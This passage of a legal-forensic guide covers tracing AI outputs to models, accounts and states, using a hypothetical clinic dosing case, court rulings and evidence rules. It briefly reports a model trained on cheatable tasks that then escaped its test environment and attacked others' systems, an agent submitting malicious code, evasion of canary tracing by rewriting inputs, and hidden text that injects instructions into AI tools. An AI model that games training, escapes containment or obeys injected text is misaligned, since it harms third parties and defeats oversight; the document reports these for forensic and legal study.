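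The grades can help investigators avoid claiming too much, but a court shouldn't use them to rank witnesses, because the investigator with the most access is often the company with the most to lose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that even white-box methods, such as tracing an output to training data, provide indications and not automatic proof. Real cases also don't fit neatly into the three levels, since the patient's expert can download C's weights without seeing its training data or the host's logs. Nobody has yet evaluated Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed workflow on a set of real investigations.

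Some experiments are practical only for a developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed it to cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models behaved as badly. This supports the theory that flawed training can cause this behaviour, but it doesn't prove that flawed training caused Mythos 5's attacks. A claimant who alleges a training fault would have to ask a court to order the provider to run or disclose such a comparison.

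### The people between the output and the harm

An AI output usually harms someone only after a person acts on it. In the AISI incident, the project's human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but observed that it was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

The clinic's staff may also have made the mistake before the assistant answered. The record system's edit history can show whether they did. If a clinician typed 500 mg at 10:02 and the assistant displayed 500 mg at 10:05, A was not the source of the dose, though it may have made staff less likely to correct it. If the clinician first typed the dose at 10:07, the output probably caused the entry.

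Replaying the model can't show whether staff would have followed its answer. If wrong doses reached the record as often as harmful suggestions did in the Kenyan clinics, about 7 of A's 12 wrong doses and 2 of C's 3 would enter it. These figures are guesses for Portugal, because staff there may check doses differently and some errors are easier to notice than others.

The expert can test whether the assistant's answer influenced the decision by showing the original screen to perhaps 40 clinicians with similar training and asking what dose they would give. Another 40 would see the same patient's details without the answer. If 22 of the first group and 2 of the second choose the harmful dose, the answer probably influenced the decision. The results would be harder to interpret if the participants knew about the lawsuit, or if they had ten quiet minutes for a decision that the clinic's staff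 made in one.

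## Linking the model to a deployer, an account or a state

Even conclusive proof that A wrote the clinic's answer would not show who was using A. A watermark like Claude's contains no information about the customer, many firms send questions to the same version of A, and the makers of C and D have no record of who runs their models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that accounts exist only at the company that hosts a model, so only that company's records can connect an output to an account. The claimant must then link the account to a person, a firm or a government.

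### Accounts, payments and API keys

A provider's account record usually contains a name, an email address and payment details. The payment details are often the most useful, because banks normally check their customers' identities, while a provider may accept any name with a working email address. A claimant with a court order can get the cardholder's name from the bank. This does not identify the payer if the card was stolen or prepaid, and even with a genuine card it identifies only the payer.

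Software identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. If A's provider finds the clinic's answer in its log for 10:05 on 3 March, under a key it issued to the German firm, that links the answer to the firm's account. But the firm may use one key for all the clinics it serves. In that case, the firm's own records are needed to connect the request to this clinic, unless the firm attached a customer number to each request, as some providers allow.

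The firm may reply that someone stole the key. Programmers sometimes leave keys in public code by mistake, and criminals collect them. Microsoft sued one such group in Virginia in December 2024, alleging that it had used customers' credentials to reach AI services on Microsoft's cloud and had resold the access. Two months later Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An investigator who traced an image the group generated through account records alone would have blamed the customer whose key was used.

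To test the German firm's claim that its key was stolen, an expert can compare the disputed request with the key's ordinary traffic. If the request came from the firm's usual server and contained its standing instructions, a thief would have needed much more than the key. If it came from an unfamiliar country, without the instructions and in a burst of unrelated requests, theft is plausible.

Resold access can hide the user even if nobody has stolen anything. If the firm bought access to A through a reseller, like the undocumented services that Zhang and colleagues tested, the account at A's provider belongs to the reseller. Requests from thousands of customers may arrive under the same key, so the claimant also needs the reseller's records, if it kept any.

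### Hosting and network records

Providers often log the network address each request came from, and an internet or hosting company can look up which customer was using that address. Many customers may share one address, so the claimant should also supply the exact time and the port number, which distinguishes one connection from another. If the nurse used a phone's mobile connection, the address would distinguish the nurse's request from one sent by the German firm's server.

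An IP address identifies a machine or a connection, not the person using it. A virtual private network replaces the user's address with its own, and an intruder can send requests from someone else's computer. The hostname that helped link the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI belonged to a private network, but the address of a rented server leads only to the renter, who may have used a false name.

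For C and D, the hosting company's customer and billing records serve the same purpose as the provider's records for A. If someone runs C on their own computer, no outside company has a record of the question or the answer. Investigators then have to trace the computer from where the output appeared, such as the email account that sent it or the website that published it. On that computer they might find saved prompts and a file whose hash matches the public release of C. The file alone proves little, because anyone can download it. A saved output that contains the disputed text and dates from before the text appeared elsewhere would be much stronger evidence.

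### Planting a signal for an agent to read

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace a single incident through such records, but each case takes a separate inquiry across several companies. They propose a faster method for AI agents that are still active and run on a hosted model. The victim can see what such an agent does but not which account it runs under, while the provider can see the account but not what the agent does outside the provider's own service.

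Suppose an agent is messaging the clinic's patients, posing as the clinic and asking for money. The protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police, takes over one patient's side of the chat and puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into a reply. The agent has to pass the reply to its model in order to answer it.
2. The police note the time and send the canary, with a narrow time window, to each provider that takes part.
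3. Each provider searches the inputs its models received in that window.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or return the candidates to the police for legal process.

The simplest canary is a made-up reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. In the tests, an exact text search found every code planted in a conversation or a server's response, as long as the operator was not trying to remove it. But a careful criminal can destroy the code by having another program paraphrase every incoming message.

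Against such an operator, the police would use several ordinary features of meaning or style, such as a caller's anger or habit of returning to one topic. Each feature appears in many real conversations, so the police choose a secret combination, and the provider uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain most of it. Chocron and colleagues tested combinations of five features. They measured how often the provider found a marked session without interference, after a program rephrased all the agent's inputs, and after a program that knew the full list of possible features rewrote any it found.

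| What the agent was doing | Features required | Found, no interference | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversing by message | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting works well in conversation because each feature appears in only a few places, but it also damages the messages. In a separate test with nine features, it removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which a scammer would probably need. An operator could instead drop every conversation that looked as if it might be marked. With nine features planted and six required, the operator would have abandoned 84% of ordinary conversations.

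At that stricter setting the provider found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. If a large provider had 50,000 other conversations active in the window, about 100 would match by chance, and any one match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one. Ranking the matches helps, and the police could repeat the test with new features while the agent was still talking. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the expected number of false matches would fall from 100 to 0.2, though the chance of finding the right conversation both times would fall to 62%. A single match should therefore prompt a request for account records rather than an accusation.

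The error rates may also be lower than they would be in real use. A small language model wrote the test conversations, and the hacking tests used 15 custom exercises, with only 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches. In the web and hacking tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to detect the mark.

The protocol proposed by Chocron and colleagues depends on the provider. They assume that the provider keeps logs linked to accounts, searches them honestly and doesn't warn its customer, and they exclude the case where the provider colludes with the operator. The protocol doesn't compel a provider to take part. It doesn't work for a model on the operator's own machines, but it does cover open-weight models that a hosting company runs.

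The clinic's patient can't plant a canary in a conversation that is already over. But Chocron and colleagues also count a long input passage as a canary if it is unique in the time window, and the staff's question at 10:05 probably is. If the German firm has lost its log, the patient's lawyer can ask the providers of A and B, and the hosts of C and D, to search for that exact wording. A match would identify the model and the account. A's provider has a reason not to find a match, so a neutral expert should run or watch the search.

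### Agents that identify themselves

Standards bodies are working on ways for an agent to show who operates it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on this, called Web Bot Auth, since 2025. The agent signs each request to a website, and the website checks the signature with the operator's public key. Other proposals extend OAuth, the system that lets one app act on a user's account in another. The agent would present a token identifying both itself and the user who authorised it, so a hospital's log could show which doctor an agent was acting for.

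Signed requests would be better evidence than API keys. A's provider issued the German firm's API key, so it could put that key in a false log entry. It couldn't forge the firm's signature on a request, because only the firm would have the private key. If the firm had signed the clinic's question, the provider could prove to a court that the request came from someone holding the private key.

A signing key, like an API key, can be stolen. The signature may also identify only the company that runs the agent service, in which case the claimant would still need that company's account records to find the customer who gave the agent its task. The main weakness is that signing is voluntary. A criminal will leave the signature out, and a website that rejects all unsigned visitors will also reject most human visitors. Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol to work without operators registering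 or identifying themselves, which is why it needs the provider's logs.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, decided by the English High Court in November 2025, the parties disputed the links between a model, its supplier and a place of use. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some generated images contained distorted copies of Getty's visible "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermarks. Getty also sued over the copying of its photographs to train the model, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

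For the remaining trade mark claim, both sides accepted that Getty had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version had produced at least one image with each logo in the United Kingdom. Results from one version could not be used as proof for another, because Stable Diffusion's developers had trained the versions on different data with different filters.

| Version | Logos that a real UK user had probably received | Routes for which Stability was responsible |
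|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Getty Images and iStock | Its API, and its DreamStudio website for 1.4 |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty Images only | All |
| XL and 1.6 | Neither | All |

Users could also download versions 1.1 to 1.4 from the GitHub and Hugging Face pages of CompVis, a German university research group. Getty argued that Stability was responsible for those too, because Stability had supplied the computing power for training, its chief executive had referred to "our" model in messages, and its website linked to the pages. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith read the messages as those of collaborators and treated the links as information about where to find the model. The licence for these versions named two researchers "and contributors" as copyright owners, whereas the licence for version 2.0 named Stability. Getty had also expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with the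 researchers.

In the clinic's case, a company that had only rented computers to C's developers could use the same reasoning. The company that hosted C for the German firm could not, because it ran the model itself, as Stability did with DreamStudio.

Getty had collected images that real users had posted, but nobody knew which version of Stable Diffusion had made most of them. The judge used dates where she could. She attributed four images from 27 August 2022 to version 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 or 1.4, because those versions had come out five days earlier and no later version existed yet. Getty had attributed another image to XL, but it was dated 4 March 2023 and XL was first released on 13 April, so she found that a development version had made it. She refused to attribute an image whose sender had complained about "AI systems like Stable Diffusion", DALL-E and Midjourney, because any of the three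 might have produced it.

None of the posted images could be shown to have come from a user in the United Kingdom. The judge inferred use there because nobody had suggested that the model behaved differently in different countries, and Stability had conceded that the logos appeared to a "non-trivial" extent in the first versions. A German court might have found this inference harder to draw because it applies a higher standard of proof.

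Getty's lawyers had also generated images with the logos in Britain, but the judge counted only the results of prompts that real users would type. She accepted short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", since users had posted images made with those phrases. She rejected prompts copied from Getty's own captions, because in a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one matched a caption for five words or more. For XL and 1.6, about 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce a logo failed. Other experiments produced four images with logos, but their prompts were copied or reworded from captions, or contained Getty's name. An expert who replays the clinic's question should likewise use the staff's wording, not a version chosen to make A fail.

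Stability held more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated, which were better evidence than either side used. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that disclosure would be disproportionate, and Getty stopped asking for them. The judge held that Getty could not later complain about the gap in its evidence. A random sample might have been enough. If one image in 100,000 had a logo, a sample of a million would contain about ten, and account records might have shown which of those came from users in the United Kingdom.

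Stability also argued that users, who write the prompts, were responsible for the images. The judge accepted that users had some control, but found that they did not want the logos and that Stability was responsible for the training data that caused them. She held Stability responsible even for the second versions, which people could run on their own computers. The ruling was about whether Stability had "used" a trade mark, so the clinic's patient could cite it against a model's provider only by analogy.

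Getty won on a few example images, and the judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending.

### Attributing an operation to a state

Suppose an AI agent shuts down the computers of several Portuguese hospitals, and Portugal accuses another government. The country where the model was developed is weak evidence of who used it. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, an American product, in a spying campaign against roughly thirty targets.

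The main rules on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army or a ministry, and under Article 7 this is true even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of private people only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' violations of humanitarian law merely because it had financed, organised and equipped them, selected targets and planned operations. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations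 in which the violations occurred.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system run by a military cyber command falls under Article 4 even if no human chose the particular action. If the accused government had only paid for a private group's access to the model, Portugal would have to satisfy Article 8, and the payment would not be enough. The provider's log might help, because it could contain the operator's written instructions to the agent. But instructions written by the group would show what the group wanted, so Portugal would still need evidence that an official had dictated them.

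Portugal might trace the agent's commands to a server in a foreign ministry, but another state or a criminal may have broken into the server and sent them from there. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study by international experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, says that an operation's origin in government infrastructure, or its reporting back to such infrastructure, is "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State" (quoted in Malik and colleagues).

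Malik and colleagues set out a framework that requires separate proof at three levels: technical (which state's system acted), operational (who deployed it) and command (who was in charge and what that person knew). For Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, they judge the technical evidence strong, but no public record identifies the unit or commander that authorised it. For NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017, they consider the technical level resolved by a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, which cites reused code and overlapping infrastructure, but the command chain is undocumented. For Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China, even the technical evidence is weak, because the intruders deliberately avoided leaving distinctive traces.

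Separating the levels is useful because forensic reports often go from a server to a government in one step. But "resolved" overstates the NotPetya evidence, because an indictment is only an accusation and no court has tried the six officers. The operational level also requires more than Article 4 does, because it calls for a record identifying the unit or commander. A state is responsible for its army's conduct whether or not anyone can identify the officer who gave the order. If Portugal could prove that the other state's cyber command had run the agent, it would not need to name the officer, though international courts expect stronger proof for graver accusations.

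The name matters for prosecuting an individual. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes military commanders liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures. Malik and colleagues note that an autonomous system may act too quickly to give its commander any warning. They also warn against arguing that a commander who knew a system's capabilities should have known how it would act. The appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a similar argument under its own statute in *Blaškić*, requiring information that had actually put the commander on notice.

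## Writing an expert opinion a court can use

No test of the clinic's answer is enough on its own for an expert to write that "the text is from A". A classifier's error rates measure how often it names A when A wrote the text, and how often it names A when another model did. The conclusion that A wrote this answer also depends on questions outside the expert's field, which the judge has to decide, such as whether the nurse used a private phone and whether the German firm's witnesses are honest.

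The expert can avoid claiming more than the evidence supports by reporting a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two rival hypotheses. The 2025 interpretation and reporting parts of ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, likewise have the expert evaluate a finding against competing hypotheses instead of stating which one is true. They cover forensic work in general, so an expert on AI text still has to measure the error rates.

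Confusing a classifier's error rate with the chance that its verdict is wrong can badly mislead a court. Suppose the classifier names A for 4% of the texts that B wrote. This is the chance of naming A if B wrote the text, but a lawyer might take it as the chance that B wrote the disputed answer and conclude that there is a 96% chance that A did. Now suppose there were 21 equally likely candidates, and the classifier named A for 90% of A's texts and 4% of the texts by each of the other 20. If it named A for the disputed answer, the probability that A wrote it would be only 53%.

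In the clinic's case, a usable conclusion might read:

> The classifier attributed the answer to model A. In tests on edited Portuguese answers of similar length, it attributed to A 90% of the texts by A, 4% of those by B, 4% of those by C and 2% of those by D. This result is therefore 22.5 times as probable if A wrote the answer as if B or C did, and 45 times as probable as if D did. These figures do not cover any other model.

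The expert should give a figure for each model because "not A" covers several hypotheses, and a finding may be much more probable under one of them than under another.

### Combining the findings in the clinic's case

A judge will usually want to know what the findings show when taken together. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the German firm has lost the text of the original answer, so the expert can test only the copy that the clinic's staff edited. Before the tests, the four models are equally likely to have written the answer. A's watermark detector reports "not detected", as it does for 97% of A's answers after this much editing and for practically all texts by other models. The classifier attributes the text to A.

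The expert combines these by multiplying each model's starting probability by the probability of each finding under that model, then dividing each product by the sum of all four products.

| Model | Starting probability | "Not detected" | Classifier names A | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.218 | 90% |
| B | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 4% |
| C | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 4% |
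| D | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 2% |

The 90% figure holds only if one of the four candidate models wrote the answer. The nurse may have used a different chatbot, or a reseller may have supplied a different model. Suppose this fifth model and the original four each have a 20% probability before the classifier is run, and the classifier attributes a quarter of the fifth model's texts to A. The probability that A wrote the answer then falls to 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.25), or 71%, which is probably too low for a German court.

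The result is sensitive to what the court believes about the fifth model, so the expert should show several versions:

| Assumption about the fifth model | Probability that A wrote the answer |
|---|---|
| It does not exist | 90% |
| It starts at 2%, and the classifier names A for 25% of its texts | 88% |
| It starts at 20%, and the classifier names A for 25% of its texts | 71% |
| It starts at 20%, and the classifier names A for 94% of its texts | 46% |

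The last row is realistic for a model that writes like A, because Ko and colleagues' classifier attributed 93.8% of one unlisted model's texts to Claude.

Suppose the firm finds a log entry for 10:05 that names A's exact version but doesn't include the text. The firm's software would produce such an entry 95% of the time if A answered and 1% of the time if another model did, a likelihood ratio of 95. A probability of 71% equals odds of about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying by 95 gives odds of about 237 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. An entry with only a product alias, such as "model-a-latest", is much weaker evidence, because the router may have written it before sending the question to another model. If such an entry would still appear 95% of the time when A answered but 20% of the time when another model did, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, and the probability that A answered rises to only 92%.

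The expert has to justify the 1%. If the expert sends 300 test questions through the firm's software and finds no wrong log entries, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But this test covers only honest mistakes. If the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that the log would list A falsely because the firm has a motive to blame A, the probability falls from 99.6% to about 98%. The expert can do the arithmetic for the judge but has no special knowledge of the firm's honesty.

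### The score behind "not detected"

In this example, the negative watermark result counts slightly against A, because about 97% of A's answers would test negative after this much editing, compared with 100% of an unmarked model's. The score behind that result favours A. The edited copy has 115 green tokens, which is below the detector's threshold of 129 but about nine times as probable if A wrote the answer as if an unmarked model did.

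Using this ratio instead of the verdict raises A from 71% to 96% without any log entry, so A's provider has a reason to disclose only the verdict.

The ratio of nine depends on how well the expert imitated the staff's editing. If A's answers still averaged 130 green tokens after editing, a count of 115 would be halfway between A's average and the 100 expected by chance, and would favour neither side. The expert should state how much of the text the staff changed and the basis for that figure.

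### Findings that share a source

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two findings is valid only if the findings are independent, given which model wrote the text. The watermark score and the "not detected" verdict fail this condition because the verdict is derived from the score, so the expert can use only one of them.

Two classifiers' results can also fail to be independent, though less obviously. Suppose the expert trained a second classifier on the same samples, and it has the same error rates and also names A. The first classifier's likelihood ratio averages 27 across B, C and D. In the version with four models, multiplying the odds by 27 again would raise the probability of A from 90% to 99.6%. But both classifiers will probably misattribute a text by B that happens to resemble A's writing. If the second classifier repeats the first one's mistakes 80% of the time and its correct answers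 98% of the time, it adds a likelihood ratio of only 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability of A to about 92%.

The watermark score and the classifier also depend on the same words. If D's maker trained D on A's answers, D's texts may resemble A's and carry traces of A's watermark, so both tests would err toward A. The expert can account for this by running both tests on the same several hundred texts from each model, counting how often the two findings occur together, and using that combined rate in place of the two separate ones.

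Records can share a source too, as the German firm's log and usage report may. A bill from A's provider is a better check on the log, because it comes from another company that had no reason to help the firm.

### How US judges screen expert evidence

If the patient sues A's provider in the United States, a judge will decide whether a jury may hear the expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony rests on a reliable method. They may consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, its error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) lets a judge exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's role to technical experts such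 as engineers.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these principles. Many courts had left doubts about an expert's method to the jury, so a 2023 amendment wrote into the rule that the side offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. An expert who measured the error rate of the clinic's classifier on unedited English text and then applied it to edited Portuguese would leave the kind of gap that *Joiner* describes.

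Courts have not always examined error rates that closely. Afroze writes that in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) a federal appeals court accepted STRmix, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for mixed DNA samples, without requiring separate error rates for more complex samples. In the clinic's case, an overall error rate could hide a similar difference between models, because the classifier names A for 2% of one model's texts and 25% of another's.

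Courts also differ on whether the other side can see the software's source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of another DNA program to show its code to the defence under a protective order. Courts in Pennsylvania and California had earlier declined to order this. An expert who relies on A's private watermark detector should expect the other side to ask for its code, or at least for test results from the version that produced the score.

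### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers AI that a testifying expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone without expertise presents the output. For example, an employee of the German firm might print a detector's result page and read out "A detected" in court without knowing how the detector works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence.

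The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem that needed a rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts already faced such a problem, especially in criminal cases.

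In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could rely on other proof. Some commentators had suggested using unbiased validation tests as that proof. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

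Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Under Bellin's proposal, the exceptions to this rule would determine which AI outputs a court admits. The committee is sceptical of using hearsay law for AI outputs, because hearsay law's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

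A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected fakes. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft would not cover the clinic's answer, because both sides present it as AI output. It could cover the German firm's log if A's provider alleged that the firm had used AI to fabricate it. The committee's reporter proposes listing warning signs such as inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and a missing original file. The committee has not approved this draft either.

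Until a new rule exists, the German firm's safest course is to call an expert who understands the detector and can answer questions about its errors.

### English and civil-law courts

A party in an English civil court needs the court's permission to use an expert, though there is no Daubert hearing. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules limits expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The report must give the substance of the expert's instructions, identify who carried out each test, and summarise the range of opinion where experts differ. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), the UK Supreme Court also asked whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the evidence.

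AI output alone would probably not qualify as an expert opinion. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that machine-generated expertise becomes admissible only when a human expert understands it, takes responsibility for it and can be cross-examined about it. The firm asks whether the expert would otherwise be the system, its developer or the person who ran it.

In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal also criticised an expert for using likelihood ratios to compare a shoe with a footprint, because reliable statistics on footwear did not exist. The clinic's expert can avoid this problem by measuring error rates on hundreds of texts. No comparable test exists for the firm's honesty, so the expert should not present a number for it as a finding.

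In Germany, the court normally appoints the expert and sets the questions. A report that one side commissions counts as part of that side's argument, though the judge must address it if it contradicts the court's expert. A Portuguese court can appoint one expert or a panel of up to three, with each side naming one. Judges in both countries weigh the result freely, so evidence from a weak method is usually given less weight rather than excluded. If a German court asks its expert whether A wrote the clinic's answer, the expert can still give the probability of each finding under each model and explain why the tests can't support a yes or no.

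### When the expert uses AI

Admission also depends on how the expert prepared the report. In 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. Homeowners who sued allege that 3M failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M paid an expert $90,000, at $475 an hour, for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). After one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a document that looked AI-generated, the expert had to produce 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

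*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the expert asked for an "exceptional" report and told ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The prompt is more damaging than the percentage because it set the conclusion before the analysis. It would have been just as damaging in an email to a human assistant.

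Courts have reacted less severely when an expert's opinion could stand without the AI. A federal court in New York admitted an expert who had finished his report on a defective axe and then asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to its handle, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. In another case, an expert cited sources that an AI tool had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling that this might justify costs and cross-examination but not exclusion, because his scientific method was otherwise reliable. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) warn in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that other courts may exclude such an opinion entirely.

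Experts in American cases should expect to disclose their AI prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert whose team had used AI to choose the documents she reviewed and had not kept a complete record of the prompts. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires experts to disclose that basis.

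The clinic's expert has to use AI, because the reference samples come from the models, and should keep every prompt, output, version name and failed run. The expert should not use any of the four suspect models (A, B, C and D) to analyse the evidence. Using even an unrelated model to read the other side's documents is risky because, as Taylor Wessing notes, a file can contain white text that people can't see but an AI tool reads as instructions.

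### Turning detection rates into legal thresholds

Some researchers want to go beyond likelihood ratios and set a score at which evidence is legally sufficient. In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) tested signed metadata and three watermarks, separately and together, on 12,000 AI-generated image, audio and video items, before and after altering them in six ways. They did not test text. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, the combined system detected 99.9% of unaltered items, 92.1% after ordinary changes such as compression and cropping, 78.4% after another model had regenerated the item, and 41.3% after attacks designed to remove watermarks.

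One proposal for domestic courts is to set a likelihood ratio of at least 10 as the default threshold for admitting an item as authentic, which each jurisdiction should then adjust. But a fixed ratio cannot settle what a court should believe. If A is one of two equally likely candidates, a ratio of 10 makes it 91% probable that A wrote the text. If A is one of 21 equally likely candidates, the same ratio makes it 33% probable.

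Their calculation also has a fault that makes it unusable as published. It scores the signed metadata, the watermark and a cryptographic proof of origin from 0 to 1, and combines the scores as follows:

L = 1 − (1 − 0.60a)(1 − 0.30b)(1 − 0.10c)

Here a, b and c are the three scores, and the procedure admits an item if L / (1 − L) is at least 10. Even if all three scores are perfect, L is 0.748 and the ratio is only about 3, so the procedure would reject an item that passed every check. Yet the paper reports that the combined system meets the threshold even after another model has regenerated the item. If the ratio were calculated directly from the measured rates, it would be 41.3% / 0.1%, or 413, after the watermark-removal attacks. That is well above 10, but the paper classes those results as contestable.

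The formula also assumes that the three checks are independent, because each relies on a different technology. But a thief with access to the company's systems might forge the signature and add the watermark, and both checks would then be wrong together.

Many legal scholars object to any such threshold because they think a standard of proof is not a probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organiser sued one spectator at random, the probability that this person had not paid would be 50.1%, but few people would find that a fair basis for judgment. In the clinic's case, suppose the German firm sends 60% of its questions to A, and there is no other evidence. The probability that A wrote the answer is then 60%, but a judge might well refuse to find against A's provider because nothing connects A to this particular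 question.

An English court that decides each link in a claim separately could find every link proved even though the whole claim is more likely false than true. Suppose it is 80% probable that A wrote the answer, 80% probable that the request came from the firm, and 75% probable that the answer caused the injury. If these are independent, the whole claim is only 48% probable.

The English Court of Appeal rejected a purely numerical approach to proving cause in *Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013), a dispute over whether a cigarette or an electrical fault had started a fire. It held that a judge may not accept a cause just because it is less improbable than the others. The judge must be satisfied that the cause probably happened. An expert who excludes B, C and D has therefore not proved that A wrote the clinic's answer.

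These objections apply to the judge's final decision. Likelihood ratios are still just as useful for reporting a single test or for showing that someone has counted the same evidence twice. The expert can include the combined calculation as an illustration, state its assumptions, and leave the judge to decide whether the standard of proof is met.

### Testing an opponent's report

A lawyer can use these questions to find the weak points in the other side's report:

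1. **What are the alternatives?** "Consistent with A" means little without the probability of the same finding for B, C, D and at least one unlisted model.
2. **Which texts produced the error rates?** They should match the disputed answer in language, length, editing and model version.
3. **What was the score?** Ask for the number behind "detected" or "not detected", and for the date on which the expert chose the threshold.
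4. **Where do the findings come from?** If the expert multiplied two results from the same text, program or company, ask for the rate at which they go wrong together.
5. **What changes the conclusion?** Recalculate it with a different starting probability and a less reliable log.
6. **What did the expert leave out?** Request every run, including failed tests and rejected settings.
7. **What did the expert ask AI tools to do?** Request the complete prompts and outputs, and look for a prompt that states the desired conclusion.

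## How interstate courts and tribunals weigh disputed expert evidence

If Portugal sued the government it accused of using an AI agent to shut down Portuguese hospitals' computers, its experts would run much the same tests as in the clinic's case, but different judges would weigh the results. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), a United Nations court, has 15 judges, no jury and almost no rules that exclude evidence. It has weighed expert opinion on sea mines, river pollution, whales and wetlands. No reported interstate case has decided what happens when only one side holds a model's logs or watermark key, so the older cases support only inferences about that.

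### What the Court can ask for

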